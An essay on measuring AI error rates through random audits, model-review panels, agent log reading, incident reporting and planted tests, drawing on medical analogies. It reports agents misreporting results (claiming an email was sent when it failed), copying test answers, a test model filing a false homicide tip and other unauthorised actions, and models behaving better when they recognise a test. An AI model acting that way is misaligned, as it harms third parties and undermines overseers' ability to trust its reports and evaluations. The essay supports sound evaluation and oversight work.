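The upper limit on the error rate is higher if the outputs are related. Experts checked 220 maths problems for *VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of competition questions, and found no errors. Treating the 209 true variants as independent gives an upper limit of 1.4%. But variants of the same question share a program that computes the answer, so one bug could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%. An agent that repeats one routine task thousands of times poses the same problem.

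Rarer errors require larger samples to measure. Measuring an error rate of 5% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 290 outputs, while measuring one of 0.5% to within 0.25 points takes about 3,060. *The Verification Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, and reports that only one of five benchmarks was large enough for reliable comparisons.

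Auditors also have to check each output completely. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. It caught none of the defective drafts when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The table applies these results to an invented company that can make 900 lookups and has errors in 10% of its drafts.

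| Lookups per draft | Drafts checked | Defective drafts among them | Found | Apparent error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 300 | 30 | 14 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 29 | 3.2% |

Checking many drafts lightly finds more errors than checking a few thoroughly, but only the thorough check gives an accurate error rate. Hospitals face a similar choice between autopsying puzzling deaths and autopsying a random sample.

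In the software study *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled 1,220 records, and human reviewers checked a random 293 of them plus every record with a low-confidence label. They estimated accuracy from the random sample alone, because including the other low-confidence records would have overrepresented doubtful cases. About 96% of the labels the agent had assigned were correct, but it had assigned only 84% of those it should have. The reviewers removed 30 labels from the random sample and added 136. Omissions like these are easy to miss because there is no label for a reader to question.

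A company that mainly wants to stop errors may prefer to choose which outputs to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a method that uses a confidence score to decide whether to accept an AI's decision or send it to an expert. The method keeps the fraction of AI errors that go unaudited below a limit the user sets. This guarantee is valuable because confidence alone is a poor guide to what needs checking, but it depends on the expert being right.

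AI work is easier to audit than diagnosis in some ways. The output persists, no family has to consent, and a company can run the task again, although repetition won't expose an error that the model makes every time. Auditing is harder when a judgement has no reference standard. An autopsy can reveal a perforated ulcer, but no examination can settle whether a summary gave each side of a dispute fair weight. Auditors can measure only how often they disagree with the AI and with one another about such outputs. A company should report these outputs separately, because dropping them would make the work look easier to judge than it was, as happens when researchers exclude uncertain autopsies.

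### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics comes closest to a complete check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies every step, so persuasive wording can't hide a gap in the argument. The check can be quick. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that when AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, Lean had checked the proof by the time he woke up.

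Anthropic has used Lean for a much longer proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude agents worked on it for eleven days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, and nobody has to read them all to trust it.

Somebody has to read the statement because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". A correct proof of the wrong statement is like a correct reading of another patient's biopsy slide. The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check because it involves only whole numbers and powers. Most research mathematics depends on longer chains of definitions, which an AI may also have written.

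Such mistakes do happen. Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a critic who says he found none of the target statements in one book accurate, compared with Meta's figure of 56%. In a project on statistical learning theory, *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-checking. The agent couldn't prove them, but kept restructuring its proofs instead of checking whether the statements were true. A person found the mistakes by constructing counterexamples.

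Tools can reduce the amount people have to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) picks out the definitions that can change what a theorem means and leaves out those that matter only to its proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) adapts the blind second reading. It removes the AI's comments from the Lean code, has a model translate the code back into ordinary language, and compares the result with the intended theorem. Lean's public leaderboard for AI similarly divides the work between careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of the solutions.

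The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Because proofs persist, mathematicians can recheck old ones with a corrected version, whereas a pathologist who learns that a test was faulty usually can't repeat an old autopsy.

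### Models that make the same mistakes

Most AI work has no kernel to check it, so companies often ask a second model to review the first one's output. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

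Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their errors (r):

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method of reading the models' internal states, the rate rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, their average across families, reduces the rate only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts 15% of false claims reduces it slightly more, to 8.1%. In Gorbett and colleagues'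 data, pairing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. A company choosing a model as a reviewer should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who built it.

Large panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

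9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of questions, and when they all agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models judging which of two answers was better were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

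Agreement between models is more informative on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models on a panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of 530 maths problems and six of 198 science questions. Two of those six answers were actually correct but in an unexpected format. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though the errors of several other models correlated at 0.90. A company can't assume either result will hold for its own work, so it should measure how often its models make the same errors on outputs with known answers.

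A second model can still find errors that the first would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original, so the reviewer's ability may explain much of the gain. Song has no raw output from the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

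Shared errors make capture-recapture estimates of the remaining errors too low, but Gorbett and colleagues can calculate a guaranteed minimum number of shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs both also accept the true one. The method counts these six shared errors but misses the other four, where the models' answers are consistent.

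### Reviewers who see the first answer

An earlier opinion also influences models, much as a visible report influences radiologists. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models corrected 21.6% of wrong labels when they judged the cases independently but only 11.3% when the case notes included an earlier label. Confident wording also misleads judge models, so a reviewer should ideally receive the task and the output without the first model's score or closing message. A separate check should compare an agent's final report with what actually happened.

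People face the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which is probably a much higher error rate than a system used in a hospital would have. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a reader, but not how often this would happen in practice.

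Training doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Those who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% on six written cases, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

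An AI reviewer's findings can also make people see too many problems. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a person checking AI-made video advertisements marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the AI's findings were shown, but in 19% of scenes in the same advertisements when they were hidden. This result comes from only one person, but reviewers in the study accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, while a comparison with blind labels suggested that fewer than half were correct.

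Noticing an error isn't always enough to change a decision. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos, but often left their own ratings unchanged. Overruling an AI can also be risky. In an example from *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless has to justify skipping a biopsy when an AI flags the nodule as suspicious, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

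Reviewers should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's when the aim is to measure errors, but this order may not produce the best decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Overall scores did not differ significantly (85% for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for the others), but those who saw it first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI received the doctor's answer first, it often repeated that answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A company can therefore let its staff use AI in whatever way works best, and measure errors by having different people review a random sample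 without seeing the AI's answer.

### Reading an agent's logs

A blind reviewer sees only the output, but a log can show how the agent produced it. The log can therefore contradict the agent's report, as it did with the unsent email. Test results in a chart can contradict a doctor's opinion in a similar way.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sets out four principles for reading logs. Reviewers should decide what they want to find out, make sure the log contains the information they need, write explicit criteria and test them against human judgement, and work out how the behaviour they find relates to success or failure. The second principle is easy to violate. In Advani's AppWorld test, for example, the judge models were not shown the apps' replies.

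The paper applies these principles to tau-Bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks. Two models read logs of failed runs and suggested which failures were caused by errors in the test, and people then checked every task. They found flaws in 25, such as official answers that broke the airline's rules. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model could solve five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

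This is strong evidence that scores can mislead, but these errors were correct work recorded as failure. For false successes, the paper draws on earlier reports, including reports of agents that copied the answers to a test from the internet. To find such cases, reviewers have to read the logs of successful runs too. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading both successes and failures, with special attention to successes that took suspiciously few steps. A low step count works like a trigger in hospital records, so it will miss errors that leave no such sign. Dubois and colleagues found that even a search for refusals missed some, because models refused in many different words.

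A more structured approach could borrow from medical record review. The questions below are a proposal adapted from the Safer Dx checklist, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | Example of a problem |
| --- | --- |
| Does anything in the log contradict the final report? | The mail server returned "failed", but the agent reported that it had sent the email |
| Did the agent check the result after acting? | It promised a refund without looking at the database |
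| Did it complete every part of the request? | It handled the first of two requests and closed the conversation |
| Did it follow the rules? | It cancelled a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel |

After answering these questions, the reviewer would rate how likely it is that the agent missed or misreported something the available evidence showed. Reviewers should read a random sample of successful runs as well as the ones that look suspicious.

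Studies suggest that people can agree quite well on whether an agent finished its task. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), compared with 0.43 for the Swiss record reviewers. They usually agree less on what went wrong. In *CodeTracer* (2026), kappa was 0.73 for which step caused the failure. Reviewers in *ATBench* (2026) matched the final labels 85% of the time on where a risk came from, but only 67% on how the agent had failed.

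The meaning of a high agreement score depends on how the reviewers reached it. Three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.85 in their fifth round of comparing labels. Two reviewers in *Failure as a Process* (2026) reached 0.78 to 0.94, but both had started from a draft written by Claude and could have agreed by leaving the same mistakes uncorrected.

Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers have found the cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared reviewers' labels with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each point. A careful human reader and Claude Opus 5.5 both avoided flagging successful runs, but in failed runs they mostly marked steps where the chance of success had already fallen or did not change. As in medicine, an error becomes easier to see once its consequences appear. Unlike a doctor, an AI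 company can go back to an earlier step and see whether a different action would have helped.

Reading logs takes a lot of work, but a model that reads them instead is another judge that somebody has to check. On the airline test, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but they also flagged 12 and nine tasks, respectively, that the human reviewers considered sound. The paper's defence of using models is that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than carrying out a long task. That is reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether the mail server returned an error, but Advani's judges did poorly at the broader question of whether an agent had succeeded. It is probably best to have models pick out logs for people to read, and to have people also read a random sample of the rest to find out what the models missed.

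### Whether medical methods suit AI

Critics of this borrowing argue that safety practices work in medicine and aviation because those fields are well understood. A surgical checklist helps because surgeons know which steps matter, whereas AI developers often don't know why a model fails. The critics expect that copying the practices would mostly create paperwork, and that people would gradually get used to ignoring the problems the practices were supposed to reveal.

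The argument is stronger against checklists than against measurement. A checklist sets out how to do the work, so its designers have to know what good work requires. A random audit requires only that someone can recognise a wrong output, even if nobody knows why the model produced it. Cabot's autopsy comparisons helped show where diagnosis was weak, even though doctors at the time understood many diseases poorly.

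Audits can still become empty rituals. Reviewers in the RADPEER pilot almost never disagreed with a colleague, and AI auditors could easily disagree just as rarely if they see the first answer, have too little time or work for the team whose product they are checking. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the first answer and report to someone outside that team, and a second group should repeat some of their checks.

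AI also changes faster than medicine. The autopsy series from Boston and Zurich compared samples taken ten years apart, but a company may replace its model every few months, and the new one can make different mistakes. The company would have to repeat the audit with each new model and whenever it starts using a model for a different kind of work.

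## Carrying over follow-up, claims and test cases to AI work

Complete audits of accepted work take a lot of labor. One option that takes less is to wait for later events to reveal the errors, as researchers do when they count strokes after a diagnosis of benign dizziness or read malpractice files. Another is to give the AI tasks whose answers the testers already know, much as researchers send actors to a clinic to portray a known illness.

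### Following work after somebody accepts it

Later events are easiest to find in software. When a company merges code into the main version of a program, its records show whether anyone later reverted the change. Other kinds of work leave similar records when a customer reopens a support ticket, an editor corrects a report, or an accountant reverses a payment.

As with strokes after dizziness, some of these events would have happened anyway, because programmers also remove sound code when plans change. One way to estimate the expected rate is to look at how often they remove code that has already been in use for a while. In an invented example, a company merges 1,000 AI-written changes. Programmers revert 45 of them in the first month and about ten in each later month:

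excess reversions = 45 − 10 = 35

About 3.5% of the changes therefore probably contained an error that somebody found within a month.

The company could do the same calculation for changes written by people. If the excess for those changes were 20 per 1,000, the AI would seem to make nearly twice as many errors as people. But the company may give the AI different work, and programmers who distrust the AI may watch its code more closely and catch more of its mistakes.

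Counting reversions misses many problems. Untidy code, one of the maintainers' complaints in METR's study, can stay in a program for years without breaking anything. The unfinished restructuring that Redwood Research's author described might have caused no trouble until someone tried to interrupt the program. If another AI agent had then fixed the fault as part of a larger change, the records might not have shown a reversion.

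The company also has to record which model wrote each change, and it needs the results while they are still useful. If it replaces its model every four months, a 90-day follow-up of a model's first month of work ends just as the company stops using that model.

Often, no later event shows whether an AI tool's advice was right. If the tool recommends rejecting a loan application and the bank agrees, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. An error in an analysis of why sales fell in March may never be discovered. Readers can only find out what a summary left out by reading the original document. As with overdiagnosed cancers, following these cases for longer doesn't reveal the errors.

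Sometimes the event that reveals an error comes too late to prevent the harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transfers, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends monitoring systems that can stop an agent while it is working. Follow-up can still measure how often such actions go wrong, but it can't protect the first person affected.

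### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submitted tip, in which the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

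Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

The tip went into the police department's records, where it looked like a vague message from an anonymous witness. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records marked it as spam and the system never forwarded it to the police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

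Follow-up would not have found this error, because nothing happened afterwards. Even if the tip had reached a detective, the error might have stayed hidden. The detective would have looked for a witness who did not exist, found no one, and probably filed the tip with the many honest ones that also led nowhere.

Anthropic found the tip to the police through a kind of record review, and earlier reviews had not revealed it. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The tip was already 12 days old when Anthropic announced this, but that review was about break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

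Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. A random audit of 400 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. For errors this rare and serious, a company also needs to search all its logs automatically, though this finds only the kinds of errors someone thought to look for.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases identified by then had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip and for the 20 visa applications that a test model sent to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The department processed none of them. But the small impact is also part of the reason nobody outside the company raised the alarm.

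### Lawsuits and incident databases

A lawsuit or a public report requires not only a later event but also somebody who notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and thinks it worth pursuing. As with malpractice claims, most errors probably never reach that point.

Courts are an exception for false citations, because lawyers have good reason to look up their opponents' sources. In one copyright case, an Anthropic employee's expert report contained a citation for which Claude had given the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false author and title (Fortune, 2025). The error came out after a lawyer for the other side challenged the citation. In an office memo, a citation with a working link would probably have passed as correct.

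Public databases collect cases like these. Entry 1499 in the AI Incident Database, dated May 2026, lists Anthropic as the alleged developer of an AI system and a law firm as the user. It lists the parties to a court case and "judicial integrity" among those allegedly harmed. The entry is based on two reports, and software assigned its risk category, "false or misleading information".

If the database numbers its incidents consecutively, it held about 1,500 at that point. Advani's study alone counted 2,041 false successes in simulated work. Those errors harmed nobody and would not belong in the database, but the comparison gives some idea of how many similar errors in real work could go unreported.

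*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that existing AI incident databases depend on voluntary submissions from the public and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that have the logs. An entry can therefore show that a kind of error happens, but it often can't show why, and malpractice files are much better for finding causes.

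Governments have started to require reports from companies. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI by November 2025, and the EU's were not yet in force. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force required AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan reports that the task force's statement specified no penalties.

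These rules make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an incident, but a company can't report one it hasn't noticed. Even a rule requiring a report within a day would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by only about eight days.

Penalties can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim point out that systems for learning and systems for holding companies accountable usually need opposite designs, so few systems try to do both. Their preferred example of a voluntary system is US aviation's, which NASA runs because it doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity to people who report. British radiologists keep their learning meetings separate from the monitoring of individuals for much the same reason.

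Wei and Heim also want reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses should far outnumber injuries, and the police tip was arguably a near miss. But a near miss has no victim to complain about it, so these reports depend even more on the company looking for such events.

### Reporting AI errors in hospitals

Hospitals already have systems for reporting patient-safety incidents, and some are extending them to cover incidents involving AI. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two examples. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a flag that lets staff mark an incident as involving AI. Reviewers who know both medicine and AI then help look for the cause. MedStar Health has a similar mechanism, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors research, calls it "a weak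 solution".

His reason is that staff may see the problem without suspecting the AI. Suppose an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a recorded consultation, leaves out a patient's remark about a drug allergy. A month later, another doctor prescribes the drug and the patient has a reaction. A nurse would reasonably report this as a prescribing error. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's AI evaluation programme, adds that patients and staff may not know AI has influenced the care.

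It might be more reliable for the record system itself to log which AI tools contributed to each document. Reviewers could then check for AI involvement in every incident, including those that staff blamed on something else. They would still miss errors that never led to an incident.

Claims also depend on who is liable. Ratwani explains that contracts for electronic health records typically protect the software vendor and leave the hospital responsible, and he sees something similar happening with AI. If he is right, a malpractice insurer's files will show claims against doctors and hospitals even when an AI made the first mistake, and a count of lawsuits against AI companies would be a poor measure of how often their products contribute to harm.

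### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Testers who know the right answer can find errors without waiting for someone to complain. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test in which researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. The questions about voting rules make good test cases because election offices publish the answers.

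Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

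Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Someone who relied on those dates might have discovered the mistake when trying to register. If a chatbot had instead wrongly told a voter that the deadline had passed, the voter might have stayed home and never found out.

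Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Programmers use this interface to build their own products, and it can lack instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to the public chatbot. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

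The objection is reasonable in principle. An actor who sees a doctor in a research office instead of the clinic may get a different consultation, and most voters use the public chatbot. The reply answers much of the objection, but results described as "comparable" could still differ meaningfully. The best way to settle this would be to publish separate error rates for the two interfaces, using the same questions on the same days.

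The 13.9% also doesn't measure the share of users who got a wrong answer, because people use some chatbots much more than others. Suppose voters asked ChatGPT ten times as many questions as Claude, and ChatGPT got 10% wrong while Claude got 33% wrong. The average of the two error rates would be about 22%, but only 12% of the answers voters received would be wrong.

Other tests of voting information found quite different rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a September study in which nearly a third of the answers were incomplete or outdated. "Incomplete" is a broader standard than "wrong", so applying it to the same answers would probably turn up more faults. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, set a harder task and had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the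 chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in, and ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri.

Schaul and Duncan also found that the chatbots often repeated mistakes from websites that appeared to have been produced with AI. A tester can check whether such websites caused an error by blocking them, asking the question again and seeing whether the answer improves. Such experiments are much easier with a chatbot than with a doctor.

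None of these tests measures how reliably the same chatbots summarise a contract or plan a trip. Testers can plant only questions with known answers, but companies often want AI help most with questions nobody has answered yet. As a partial solution, a company could give the AI last year's insurance claims or engineering faults, without the outcomes, and compare its answers with what investigators eventually established. This requires care, because the model may have seen the outcomes during training.

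### When a model recognises a test

Doctors can perform better or worse when they know they are being tested, and AI models can also change their behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. The experiment grouped runs by Claude's conclusion, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

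Anthropic has also discarded results for this reason. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later submitted the police tip. In one set of tests with extreme scenarios, the model often said it was probably being evaluated, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so, so the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. The financial news site Upstox reports that suspicion of a test had a "moderate effect" on the later Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic thought it could still detect important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in trial deployments.

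Even a moderate effect can distort a measured rate considerably. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests:

measured rate = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

The test would show less than half the real rate. Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test would help only partly, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

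Most of this evidence concerns misconduct, such as blackmail in an invented company. Recognizing a test may have less effect on simple mistakes. A chatbot that relies on a website with the wrong deadline will probably give the wrong date either way. Recognition should have more effect on whether an agent skips a tedious check or admits that it hasn't finished.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to detect by copying real requests, using the same interface as customers and mixing a few planted tasks into ordinary work, as Evans did with mammograms. But realistic tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Using a simulated website keeps false tips from reaching the police, but may make the test easier for a model to detect.

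### A rate, a cause or only an example

| Method | Rate | Cause | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up | Yes, but only for errors that lead to a recorded event | Seldom, unless someone also reads the logs | The company can link each output to later events and estimate how many would have happened anyway |
| Lawsuits and incident reports | No | Sometimes, if the file includes the logs | Somebody notices the harm and suspects the AI |
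| Planted tasks | Yes, for the kinds of task included | Often, if testers repeat the task with one thing changed | The answer is known and the model treats the task like ordinary work |

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a check misses. Ratwani describes simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using drafts written by AI. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. Suppose doctors at a clinic caught the same share of real errors, and corrected ten faulty drafts in a month:

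estimated faulty drafts = 10 / 0.25 = 40

The other 30 would have gone out to patients. This calculation assumes that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors were easier to spot, more than 30 faulty messages would have gone out, and the clinic's records would list each one as approved by a doctor.
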